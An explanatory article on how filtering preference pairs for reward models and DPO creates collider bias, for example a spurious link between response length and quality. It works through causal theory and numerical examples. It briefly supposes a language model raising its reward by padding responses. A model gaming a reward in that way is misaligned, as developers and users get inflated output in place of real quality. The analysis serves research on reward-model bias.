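# Collider Bias from Filtering and Selecting Response Pairs for Preference Datasets

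## How filtering can create false associations in preference data

A preference dataset records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or an AI judge preferred. Developers use these datasets to teach language models what people want. They seldom train on every pair they collect, usually for good reasons such as reducing noise or cost, but this filtering can introduce a statistical side effect called collider bias. If the decision to keep a pair depends on two properties, such as the quality and length of the responses, those properties can become correlated in the remaining pairs even if they were unrelated in the pairs collected. A model trained on the remaining pairs can then learn to treat length as a sign of quality, even if every label is correct.

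### Preference pairs and reward models

A *preference pair* consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a *label* stating that the first response is better, that the second is, or that they tie. From many such pairs a *reward model* learns to give any single response a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

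P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

This formula depends only on differences between scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding to every score an amount that depends only on the prompt would not change any prediction. A reward model therefore learns from the differences within pairs. The two that matter here are the *quality gap*, which is the difference in quality between the two responses, and the *attribute gap*, which is the difference in some *attribute*, meaning a measurable feature other than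 quality, such as length, formatting or flattery.

The developer next trains a language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the pairs with the same logistic formula, so the language model learns a false association directly from the pairs.

Either way, the fitting procedure favours whatever predicts the winner. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RRM* that if 80% of the winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. For DPO, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, distinguish two routes by which an irrelevant attribute gains influence. Winners may have more of it on average, or the difference in the attribute between two responses may correlate with their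 difference in quality and so help predict the winner. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, which filtering helps to shape, so more pairs from the same distribution do not help.

### From pool to kept set

A developer gathers prompts, has one or more language models write responses, and groups the responses into pairs. These pairs form the *pool*. A *filter* is any rule that decides which pairs enter the *kept set*. The developer can apply it before or after raters label the pairs.

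Some filters discard ties because the formula above needs a winner. Others keep only the pairs on which several raters agree, or only those with a large *margin* (the difference between the two responses' ratings or scores). A developer with a limited labelling budget may have raters label the pairs on which several reward models disagree, hoping to learn most from those. If a reward model contradicts a label, the developer may suspect that the rater made a mistake, and remove the pair or flip its label.

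None of these rules uses length explicitly, but they can still depend on it. Many filters rely on a *scorer*, which is a reward model or AI judge, and a scorer that favours long responses carries this preference into the selection. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses a selection rule that relies on proxy reward models prone to length bias, so it balances their training data by length and adds a length penalty to keep the bias from corrupting the selection. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a reward model that selects pairs by its own loss tends to keep those that fit its current errors, and further training then reinforces the errors.

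### Confounders and colliders

The terms for this problem come from epidemiology. A variable *causes* another if changing the first would change the value or probability of the second, which a causal diagram shows with an arrow. *Conditioning* on a variable means looking at the data at fixed values of that variable. In *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), the term covers both adjusting for a variable in a regression and restricting a sample to one value of it.

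A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because age increases both foot size and reading ability. Conditioning on age removes the association.

Unlike a confounder, a *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and conditioning on it can create a false association between them instead of removing one. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins don't influence each other, but someone who hears the bell and sees tails on one coin knows that the other shows heads.

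*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) described the medical version, now called Berkson's paradox. Suppose that diabetes and gallbladder inflammation are unrelated in the population, and that either can bring a person to hospital. A hospital patient without diabetes must have come for some other reason, which is sometimes gallbladder inflammation. Gallbladder inflammation is therefore more common among non-diabetic patients than in the general population, and a researcher working from hospital records may conclude that diabetes protects against it.

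The researcher conditioned on a collider without choosing to, because hospital admissions had already selected the sample. Munafò and colleagues explain that whenever two variables both affect who ends up in a sample, any analysis of that sample conditions on a collider. They also found what looks like a real case in a British birth cohort. Among 7,046 women in the cohort, a genetic score for smoking had no association with whether the mother held a degree (odds ratio 1.01). In a sub-study that had selected participants for the availability of DNA samples, the odds ratio was 1.20. Women with degrees were more likely to be in the sub-study and women who had smoked were less likely, which would produce such a link. The evidence is thin, as the sub-study analysis had 791 women and the confidence interval starts at 1.02, but the association is in the direction the theory predicts.

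*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) argues that gender and unrelated facts such as date and place can both affect whether a text gets into a dataset. Training on that dataset conditions on inclusion, so a model can learn an association between gender and date that doesn't exist in the wider world. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) adds that this conditioning is intrinsic to the dataset, so it affects the model even if nobody includes the selection variable as an input.

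### A worked example

The basic causal diagram for preference data has three variables: the quality gap, the length gap, and whether the pair is kept. Each gap has an arrow to "kept", which makes "kept" a collider. The two gaps have no arrow between them and no common cause. Training on the kept pairs means conditioning on the collider.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 correctly labeled pairs, the longer response is better in exactly 500. A filter keeps those 500 pairs and a random half of the others.

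| | Pool | Share kept | Kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 500 | all | 500 |
| Shorter response is better | 500 | half | 250 |
| Longer response better, as a share of pairs | 1/2 | | 2/3 |

Length is unrelated to quality in the pool, but the longer response is the better one in two thirds of the kept pairs. Checking the labels wouldn't uncover the problem, because every label is still correct. A larger pool wouldn't help either, because it would produce a larger kept set with the same proportion.

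Suppose a very crude Bradley-Terry reward model uses only which response is longer and adds a bonus w to that response's score. On the pool, the best fit is w = 0. On the kept set, the best fit satisfies σ(w) = 2/3, so w = ln 2, or about 0.69. For two equally good responses, the model fitted to the kept set would predict that the longer one wins two times in three, and a language model trained against it could increase its reward by padding its responses.

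A reward model that estimated quality perfectly from the text would gain nothing from using length here, since the better response always wins. But real reward models make errors, and when they are unsure which response is better, length improves their predictions on the kept set. Models that estimate quality less accurately can gain more from this false cue.

The calculations above use an invented filter, and the direction of the bias depends on which combinations a filter favours. In Berkson's hospital example, selection makes two conditions seem to exclude each other, while here it makes quality and length go together. Some rules that respond to both the quality gap and the length gap create no association at all, which a formal test can establish.

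Kobalczyk and van der Schaar come closest to measuring this effect on preference pairs. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses are rated for several qualities, and defined a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They labelled every pair with this reward, then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs each from the same pool, selecting pairs so that the correlation between the truthfulness gap and the instruction-following gap was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

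They tested the resulting reward models on pairs in which the two gaps point in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 64.5% for the model trained at zero correlation to 62.0%, 59.7% and finally 57.8%. On fresh pairs resembling each model's own training set, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. Developers usually test on a held-back part of the kept set, so they would have noticed little of the larger drop.

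The experiment is only limited evidence about filters. The researchers selected on the gaps directly, which no ordinary filter does. Both qualities also counted towards the reward, so the models lost the ability to weigh two real causes separately rather than learning a worthless one. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, so the uncorrelated training set was the artificial one. Still, the experiment shows that selection from a single pool can change what a reward model gets right.

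*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used filtering to create a model with a bad habit for its experiments. From a collection of restaurant reviews, it kept only the positive ones that mention ambiance and the negative ones that do not. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict positive sentiment whenever "ambiance" appears, even though mentioning it should not matter. This filter is an extreme version of the one in the worked example because it removes every mismatched case. The task was sentiment classification and the distortion was deliberate, so the result does not show how strongly everyday filters distort preference data.

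### Other sources of the same pattern

Suppose the longer response wins in two thirds of the pairs in a finished dataset. A filter may have created this association, but there are two other explanations, and all three look the same in the data.

A common cause can create an association before any filtering. For example, a strong language model may write responses that are both better and longer than a weak model's, so if a developer pairs the two, quality and length will be correlated in the pool. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a similar case in which a hidden variable raised both content quality and response length, but preference depended only on content. A regression given exact lengths but only a noisy measure of content assigned length a weight of about 0.53, when the correct weight was zero. The common cause can also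 be a trait of the raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon. Their expertise affects both the responses they see and the labels they give.

The remaining explanation is that raters like the attribute itself. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents this as a direct arrow from length to the label. Such an association is real, in the sense that making a response longer would win it more votes. Still, developers may not want a model to learn every such preference. Readers who prefer a fuller answer may well be right, but few developers would defend a taste for flattery. Treating every association with length as false can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the training data by length lowered overall accuracy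 and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) draws much the same distinctions for text classifiers in general. In its example of selection, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating are correlated in the dataset. If instead people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and also more likely to vote a review helpful, then product type is a common cause of sentiment and helpfulness. Enthusiasm may also make a review more helpful by leading the reviewer to write more.

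Labels alone may not be enough to tell which of these is happening. Liu and colleagues prove this for the simple case in which quality and an attribute correlate perfectly. A model in which the attribute influences the label then fits the data exactly as well as one in which it does not. Detecting a real preference for an attribute requires changing that attribute while keeping the rest of the response the same.

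*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five attributes by having a language model rewrite responses to contain more of one attribute, then rewrite them back to obtain a fair comparison, and asking people which version they preferred. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, raters had chosen the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one response used it, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. On the edited pairs, the link with human preference was substantially stronger than in the training data for lists, but weaker for jargon. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases for lists, but in more than half for jargon, which they often favoured. People's liking for lists therefore seems largely real, while the reward models seem to have picked up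 and exaggerated an association between jargon and preference. The exact figures deserve some caution because there were only 100 edited pairs per attribute, with three judgements on each, and people may notice an attribute more when nothing else differs.

However, a test with edited pairs cannot show whether an association came from a filter or a common cause. Neither gives raters a reason to prefer the version with more of the attribute, so both kinds of association vanish in the test. Comparing the kept set with the unfiltered pool can distinguish them. An association created by the filter is absent from the pool, or at least different there, while one that comes from a common cause of the responses' quality and length is already present. A developer who saves only the kept set cannot make this comparison.

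Confounding and selection call for conflicting remedies. Veitch and colleagues show that under confounding, the predictions of a model that ignores the attribute should be unrelated to it across the whole dataset. Under selection, if the association is purely spurious, the predictions should instead be unrelated to the attribute among cases with the same label. These conditions are generally incompatible, and training a model to meet the wrong one may fail to remove the bias or discard useful information. The developer chooses the filter, unlike a hidden common cause, and can often work out how likely each pair was to survive and reweight the pairs accordingly. In the worked example, counting each surviving pair with a better short response twice brings the two thirds back to one half.

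## Working out whether a filter distorts, in which direction and by how much

A developer can often predict a filter's effect before training anything. The developer identifies what information the filter uses, calculates the link it creates between quality and an attribute, and then estimates how much of that link a reward model would learn. The last two steps need a statistical model of the pairs. The figures here are calculated from a simple model, and real preference data could differ from them.

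### What the filter reads

Some filters use only the responses and anything a program can compute from them, such as length or a scorer's score. Others use the recorded label or the votes of several raters. The difference matters because of a theorem about selected data proved in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014).

Let X stand for the prompt and its two responses, Y for the label, and S for whether the filter keeps the pair (S = 1 if it does). The developer wants the reward model to learn P(Y | X), the probability of each label for a given pair of responses. The kept set shows only P(Y | X, S = 1), the same probability among kept pairs. Bareinboim and colleagues call P(Y | X) *recoverable* if any two worlds that fit the causal diagram and produce the same kept data must also have the same P(Y | X). Their theorem is:

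P(Y | X) is recoverable if and only if Y and S are independent given X.

For someone who already knows the two responses, in other words, learning that the filter kept the pair must not change the expected label.

A filter that reads only the responses meets this condition. Its decision depends on the text and perhaps on a random draw, so it adds no information about how a rater voted beyond what the text gives, and each kept pair has the same label probabilities that it had in the pool. This guarantee covers only pairs that the filter can keep, so after a hard cut-off the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest.

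A filter that depends on the label fails the test. Suppose raters split evenly between a long response and a short one, and the filter keeps every vote for the long response but only half the votes for the short one. The long response then gets two thirds of the kept votes. Raters who favoured the long response two to one would produce the same data with no filter. No estimator can distinguish these two cases, however large the sample, and the impossibility proof uses a pair of cases like them. Filters that remove labels contradicting a reward model's predictions have this problem.

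If a filter depends only on the label, it leaves the odds ratio between X and Y unchanged, although it changes the probabilities. Medical researchers rely on this in case-control studies, which recruit people according to whether they have the disease. Filters for preference data usually compare the label with something about the responses, so developers can seldom assume that the odds ratio is unchanged.

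Filtering on votes distorts the data when the same votes determine the label. If each rater prefers response A with probability 0.7 and a developer keeps only unanimous verdicts from three raters, A wins about 93% of the verdicts kept, because 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93. The condition would hold if one group of raters decided which pairs to keep and a separate group supplied the labels, as long as nothing outside X, such as background information about the user, influenced both groups.

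A filter can fail even if it uses none of these things. Suppose that a developer keeps only the responses of one language model, which writes plainly, and that some users are experts like those Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine, who both receive more jargon and like it. A jargon-heavy response from this model is then a strong sign that the user was an expert. Unless the prompt already reveals that expertise, jargon predicts approval better in the kept set than in the pool. The responses are a collider here, since both the choice of model and the user's expertise affect them. One of the diagrams that Bareinboim and colleagues analyse has this structure.

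When the test fails, the developer needs extra assumptions or extra data. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) discusses the classic case in economics, where researchers can observe market wages only for people who have jobs. James Heckman's correction for such data assumes a linear model with normally distributed errors. Another option is to model the probability of selection explicitly.

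Extra data can replace such assumptions. Suppose that some further variable C makes label and selection independent once X and C are both known, and that the developer has recorded C and X for the whole pool. Then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S = 1) · P(c | x).

The first factor comes from the kept set and the second from the pool, so this method works only if the developer has records of the pairs that the filter rejected. In the jargon example, C would be the model that wrote each response. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, give the example of a bank that sees defaults only on the loans it issued but has income and spending records for other people too.

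### Passing the test and still misleading the model

The theorem treats X as fully known. Under that assumption, it would rule out distortion from most common filters, since a scorer that compares two responses uses only their text. But a reward model, though it receives the full text, predicts from an imperfect internal summary that may miss some of the quality. The relevant condition for such a model is that label and selection are independent given the summary. This condition usually fails, because the scorer summarizes the same text differently and its scores reflect some of the quality that the reward model misses.

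Suppose a scorer gives higher scores to better responses and to longer ones, and the filter keeps only pairs whose scores are far apart. In one kept pair, the reward model detects no difference in quality, but one response is much longer. If the longer response were worse, its length would have raised its score while its lower quality reduced it, and the filter would probably have dropped the pair. The longer response is therefore probably better. If a reward model learns to use length this way, its inference is correct for the kept pairs but fails on pairs that did not pass through the filter.

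### Filters that read both gaps and do no harm

Let Q be the quality gap and L the length gap, each measured as the first response minus the second, and suppose they are independent in the pool. A filter that uses both gaps leaves them independent if its probability of keeping a pair is a product, g(Q) × h(L). Independence means that the joint distribution of Q and L is a function of Q times a function of L, and multiplying by g(Q) and h(L) preserves that form.

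A rule that keeps a pair only if the quality gap exceeds one threshold *and* the length gap stays below another has this form, since each condition contributes a factor of 0 or 1. So do two filters applied in sequence, each using a different gap. A threshold on a sum such as Q + 0.5L does not, because the quality gap a pair needs to pass depends on its length gap.

Symmetry can also prevent a filter from creating a preference for length. Suppose a filter keeps a pair if either the quality gap or the length gap is large, whichever response the gap favours. The keep probability is no longer a product, and the *sizes* of the gaps become related, because a kept pair with a small quality gap must have a large length gap. But reversing the sign of the length gap never changes the decision, so the longer response wins exactly as often as the shorter one. A filter can create a preference for length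 only if it treats pairs in which the better response is longer differently from pairs in which it is shorter.

For filters without these protections, Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, connect the bias to a single number. They write the probability of selection as

log P(keep) = δ0 + δ1·A + δ2·B + δ3·A·B,

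where A and B are the two causes. If δ3 is zero, this is the product form. Otherwise its sign gives the direction of the bias. When B is a yes-or-no outcome, selection multiplies the odds ratio between A and B by exp(δ3). When B is continuous and a linear regression predicts it from A, selection adds δ3 times the residual variance to the coefficient.

For example, the invented filter kept every pair whose longer response was better and half of the others. If we classify pairs by which response is better and which is longer, the filter keeps the two matching combinations with probability 1 and the two mismatched ones with probability ½, so the odds ratio rises from 1 to (1 × 1) / (½ × ½) = 4.

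*The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) shows that the sign of the interaction between Berkson's two diseases can reverse the direction of the bias. It keeps the population fixed and varies only how the diseases combine to affect selection. The odds ratio in the sample is 1.504 when each disease amplifies the other's effect and 0.312 when they interact negatively.

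Gkatzionis and colleagues checked their formula on the British birth cohort that Munafò and colleagues had used. A baby's sex is determined by chance at conception, so it should be unrelated to the mother's education, and in the full cohort the coefficient linking the two was close to zero (−0.018). Among families whose child returned a questionnaire at about age 20, it was 0.116. This shift of 0.134 almost exactly matched the interaction between sex and education in a model of who took part, which was 0.133. For the mother's smoking, the interaction was −0.238 and the shift was −0.203. All six maternal traits in the study predicted participation, but only education and smoking showed clear evidence of an interaction with sex, and the researchers concluded that only these two associations were biased. So a developer who finds that a filter favours both long responses and good ones has not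 yet shown that the filter creates a link between length and quality.

The formula is exact only if the logarithm of the keep probability has the form above. In simulations with ten million cases, Gkatzionis and colleagues found that selection rules based on logistic or probit curves produced a little bias even without an interaction term. They also tested a "double-threshold" rule that kept cases with very low or very high values of a hidden variable. This rule closely resembles a filter for large margins. For every rule, keeping a smaller share of the cases produced more bias.

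These results help explain why selection had a surprisingly small effect in one simulation. Munafò and colleagues simulated nine million people, about 500,000 of whom joined a study, with a trait and an outcome each affecting the odds of joining. They then looked for a link between the outcome and a genetic score correlated with the trait. With the strongest selection they tried and a correlation of 0.3 between score and trait, all 100 confidence intervals excluded the true value of zero, but the average bias was only −0.008. One likely reason is that the trait and the outcome did not interact on the log-odds scale. When few people join, log-odds and log-probabilities are almost the same, so the probability of joining was close to a product of one factor for the trait and one for the outcome. A hard cut-off on a scorer's output is much further from such a product.

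### Direction and size in a simple model

To put numbers on a cut-off of that kind, let Q and L be independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The better response always wins, so the label depends on the sign of Q alone. The scorer favours quality but also gives some credit for length:

R = Q + 0.5L.

R is the difference between the two responses' scores. Its variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Let k be the variance of R after filtering divided by its variance before. Then for any filter that reads only R and treats the two responses symmetrically,

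Cov(Q, L) = 0.4(k − 1) in the kept set.

In the pool, the best linear predictions from R are 0.8R for the quality gap Q and 0.4R for the length gap L. Because all the variables are normal, what remains of each gap after subtracting its prediction is independent of R. The covariance of Q and L is therefore the sum of two parts. The part that runs through R is 0.8 × 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.4, and the part from the remainders must be −0.4, since the total in the pool is zero. Filtering on R multiplies the first part by k and leaves the second unchanged, so the covariance becomes 0.4k − 0.4. *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density* (Manjunath and Wilhelm, 2012) gives the general matrix version, which also gives the variances after filtering, 0.2 + 0.8k for quality and 0.8 + 0.2k for length.

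The sign of the correlation now depends on whether the filter spreads the scores out or squeezes them together. Keeping pairs with far-apart scores makes k greater than 1, so quality and length become positively correlated. Keeping pairs with close scores makes k less than 1, so the correlation is negative, because if two responses differ in length but have nearly equal scores, a difference in quality must offset the difference in length. A random subset has k = 1 and creates no correlation.

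Suppose that one developer keeps only the pairs in which R is more than one standard deviation from zero, and another keeps all the rest. Direct calculation gives these results:

| | Pool | Scores far apart | Scores close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 100% | 32% | 68% |
| k | 1 | 2.53 | 0.29 |
| Covariance of Q and L | 0 | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| Correlation of Q and L | 0 | 0.36 | −0.47 |
| Longer response wins | 50% | 77% | 38% |

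The 77% arises in the same way as the two thirds in the invented filter. The far-apart rule keeps 49% of the pairs in which the better response is longer but only 15% of those in which it is shorter, and 49 / (49 + 15) is about 77%. The last two columns have opposite signs because longer and shorter responses win equally often in the pool as a whole, so if longer responses win more often in one part of it, shorter ones must win more often in the rest.

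The share of pairs that a filter discards is a poor guide to how much bias it introduces. The developer who keeps 68% of the pool ends up with a stronger correlation than the one who keeps 32%. When the type of rule stays the same, keeping fewer pairs produces more bias, as in the simulations by Gkatzionis and colleagues, but that pattern does not hold across different types of rule.

Other scorers follow the same formula with a different constant. If R = aQ + bL, the covariance is

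ab(k − 1) / (a² + b²).

A scorer that penalises length has a negative b, which reverses every sign. A scorer that ignores length has b = 0 and creates no link, however strict the cut-off is. The constant reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the scorer weights both gaps equally. Random error in the scorer adds its variance to the denominator, which weakens the effect at a given k. If the error has variance 1, the constant in the example falls from 0.4 to about 0.22.

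The order in which a dataset lists the two responses can hide these effects. The model assumes an arbitrary order, so both gaps average zero. Suppose the developer lists the higher-scoring response first whenever the two scores are far apart. Every R is then positive, and the filter becomes a one-sided cut. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (2020) gives the formula for such cuts, taken from work by Tallis in 1965. In this case k is 0.20 and the correlation between Q and L is −0.58, although these are the same pairs in which the longer response wins 77% of the time.

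The two results are compatible because correlation measures deviations from the average. After the reordering, the first response is on average both better and longer. Correlation subtracts these averages, but the Bradley-Terry formula does not, because it has no constant term. Swapping the responses along with the label also leaves the formula unchanged. The relevant quantity is therefore the average of Q × L, with both measured from zero, which is 0.61 in either order. A developer who wants to use the correlation should first randomise the order within each pair.

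### What the reward model learns

A link in the data affects the reward model only if length improves its predictions. Suppose that the model observes length exactly but sees quality with an error, as M = Q + noise, where the noise has variance 1. A linear regression that predicts Q from M and L then gives these weights:

weight on length = (k − 1) / (3k + 2)

weight on measured quality = 5k / (6k + 4)

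| | Pool | Scores far apart | Scores close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on length | 0 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Weight on measured quality | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

The ratio of the two weights expresses the effect of length in units of quality. In a model trained on pairs with far-apart scores, one extra standard deviation of length has the same effect as gaining 0.24 units of measured quality. In a model trained on pairs with close scores, it has the same effect as losing 0.97 units, so the model would penalise length about as strongly as it rewards quality.

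For any noise variance v, this ratio is 0.4v(k − 1) / k. It is proportional to v, so it is zero when the model measures quality without error. Halving the typical size of the error, which cuts v to a quarter, would reduce the ratio from 0.24 to 0.06.

Because the regression weights average over all pairs, they can understate how informative length is in difficult cases. Suppose that two responses look equally good to the model (M = 0) but one is a standard deviation longer. In the pool, the longer one is better half the time. It is better 95% of the time among pairs with far-apart scores, and 39% of the time among pairs with close scores. A flexible reward model could learn to rely on length most when it cannot judge quality.

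Real reward models learn from labels, not from quality itself. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse this case for DPO in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. Their theorem is the formal basis for the two routes by which an irrelevant attribute can gain influence. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Some features are causal, meaning they determine how good the response is. The others are spurious, meaning that changing them alone would not change anyone's preference. Under this assumption, DPO is a logistic regression on the differences between the winner's and loser's features.

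To obtain an exact solution, they also assume that the differences in score are small enough to replace the logistic curve with a straight line, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. The error in this approximation is below 0.02 as long as z stays between −1 and 1. For one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, their solution simplifies to

w_s = (2/β) × (Σ_cc · μ_s − Σ_cs · μ_c) / (Σ_cc · Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

Here w_s is the weight that training gives to the spurious feature, and β controls how far DPO may move the language model from its starting point. μ_c and μ_s are the average differences between winner and loser in each feature. Σ_cc and Σ_ss are the averages of these differences squared, and Σ_cs is the average of their product.

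The two terms in the numerator correspond to the two routes. The μ_s term is *mean bias*, and the Σ_cs term is *correlation leakage*, in which some of the credit due to the causal feature passes to the spurious one. By the theorem, if μ_s or Σ_cs is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero too. The only exceptions are when the two terms cancel exactly or leakage happens to be zero, and according to the proof these make up a vanishing share of all possible cases.

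Exact cancellation is no coincidence, however, when labels depend only on features that the model sees fully. Suppose that the log-odds of a label are a·Q, where a is small, and that the model observes Q itself. The average differences between winners and losers are then μ_c = (a/2)Σ_cc and μ_s = (a/2)Σ_cs. Putting these into the numerator gives

Σ_cc · (a/2)Σ_cs − Σ_cs · (a/2)Σ_cc = 0.

In the set with far-apart scores, with β = 1, mean bias and leakage each equal 0.536a, so they cancel and the spurious weight is zero. They cancel because length is related to the label only through quality, so Σ_cs determines μ_s, whereas the theorem lets the two vary separately. The result also holds without the straight-line approximation. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula in features that the model sees, and the filter reads only those features, the true weights, including zero for length, also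 give the best fit to the kept set. This agrees with the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, under which such a filter leaves P(Y | X) unchanged.

When M replaces Q, leakage no longer offsets all of the mean bias, because measurement error weakens M's relation to the label. In the set with far-apart scores, mean bias is 0.513a and leakage is 0.354a, so subtracting leakage leaves 0.159a. In the set with close scores, the two terms are −0.354a and −0.107a, which leaves −0.247a. These are the regression weights from the table multiplied by a.

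Two other conditions can prevent full cancellation even if the model has a perfect measure of quality. One is a mismatch between the labels and the model's fitted curve. If the better response always wins, the labels jump at Q = 0, and a straight line fitted to the pairs with far-apart scores gives length a weight of 0.24 and quality a weight of 0.55. A logistic fit avoids this problem if trained for long enough, because only a model that relies on quality alone can predict every label correctly.

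The other condition is stopping training early. Moya and colleagues show that the first training step changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between winners and losers. In the same set of pairs, winners exceed losers by an average of 1.37 on quality and 0.65 on length, so length initially gains weight almost half as fast as quality. Later steps would have to remove that weight, so a model whose training stops early would keep part of it.

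Moya and colleagues also tested how models behave when the assumptions behind the exact solution fail. In one experiment, they passed the causal and spurious features through a random nonlinear function, so that a neural network could not read either kind directly. After ordinary training, the network chose the better option about 25% of the time when the spurious correlation was reversed, worse than guessing.

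In another experiment, the researchers trained a language model on invented choices between hotels. Attributes such as price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and number of employees only correlated with quality in the training data. Accuracy was 92% on choices like those in training, but fell to 74% when the researchers removed the correlation and to 64% when they reversed it. They built in the correlations directly, so the experiment does not measure how much a filter would contribute, but it shows that cancellation can fail in a language model as well. As a remedy, they propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses with random labels.

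The hotel results also show when a spurious weight causes harm. Moya and colleagues prove that, when score differences are small and the average gap in the causal features is unchanged, the effect on the training objective is approximately β/2 times the spurious weight times the change in μ_s. If new pairs resemble the kept set, μ_s does not change and the weight does no harm. In the normal model, winners are on average 0.65 standard deviations longer than losers in the set with far-apart scores, but the average difference in the pool is zero. A reward model trained on that set therefore loses the benefit of its length bonus when it judges unfiltered pairs.

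## Discarding ties

Developers usually discard tied pairs before training because the Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. This creates a small false link between quality and length if both affect which pairs raters call ties, but no false link if only quality does. Discarding ties can also remove pairs that would have helped a model learn to ignore length.

### Where ties come from and who discards them

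A tie can arise when a rater judges two responses equal, when several raters split evenly, or when a reward model acting as the rater gives both responses the same score. An even split gives the same average as unanimous indifference, even if each rater had a strong preference.

People call ties fairly often. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, and 21.1% when the two models were closely matched. AI judges can call ties much less often. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) used two language models to look for ties among the more than 160,000 response pairs in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. Llama 3 70B labelled the responses in 847 pairs as equally good,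 and Qwen2 72B did so for 3,553.

Several developers have published rules that exclude ties. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic kept a comparison for a 2022 assistant only if the rater's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a similar rule for Llama 3. Meta trained the model with DPO on pairs in which one response was "better" or "significantly better" than the other, and discarded pairs of similar responses.

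Some recent research still discards ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the votes on each pair in four public datasets (HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3, MultiPref and PersonalLLM) into a preference value between 0 and 1, and discards every pair with a value of exactly 0.5. In PersonalLLM the voters are ten reward models, so this rule removes pairs on which they split five to five as well as pairs they scored equally.

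### Two models of how raters call ties

Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry formula to ties in two main ways, and Chen and colleagues adapt both to DPO. In the formulas below, d = r(A) − r(B) is the difference between the two responses' rewards.

Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that raters cannot detect small differences. A rater perceives d with some random error and calls a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold, ln θ. This gives

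P(A wins) = σ(d − ln θ) and P(B wins) = σ(−d − ln θ),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one half when θ = 3. When θ = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. He wanted the odds of A winning rather than B to remain e^d, as in the Bradley-Terry model, even when raters can also call a tie. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. These conditions lead to

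P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / D, P(B wins) = e^(−d/2) / D and P(tie) = 2ν / D,

where D = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν. The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and equally good responses tie half the time when ν = 1.

To find what remains after a developer discards the ties, divide each win probability by the sum of the two. In Davidson's model, D cancels:

P(A wins, given no tie) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)) = σ(d).

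The remaining labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with the same rewards as before.

In the Rao-Kupper model, the log-odds among the remaining labels are

ln[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = d + ln[(1 + θe^d) / (θ + e^d)].

For small d, the second term is approximately d(θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so the log-odds are about 2θ/(θ + 1) times d. This factor equals one plus the probability that equally good responses tie. With θ = 3, a reward model that fits these labels would overstate small reward differences by 50%. For large d, the second term levels off at ln θ, which is about 1.1 when θ = 3.

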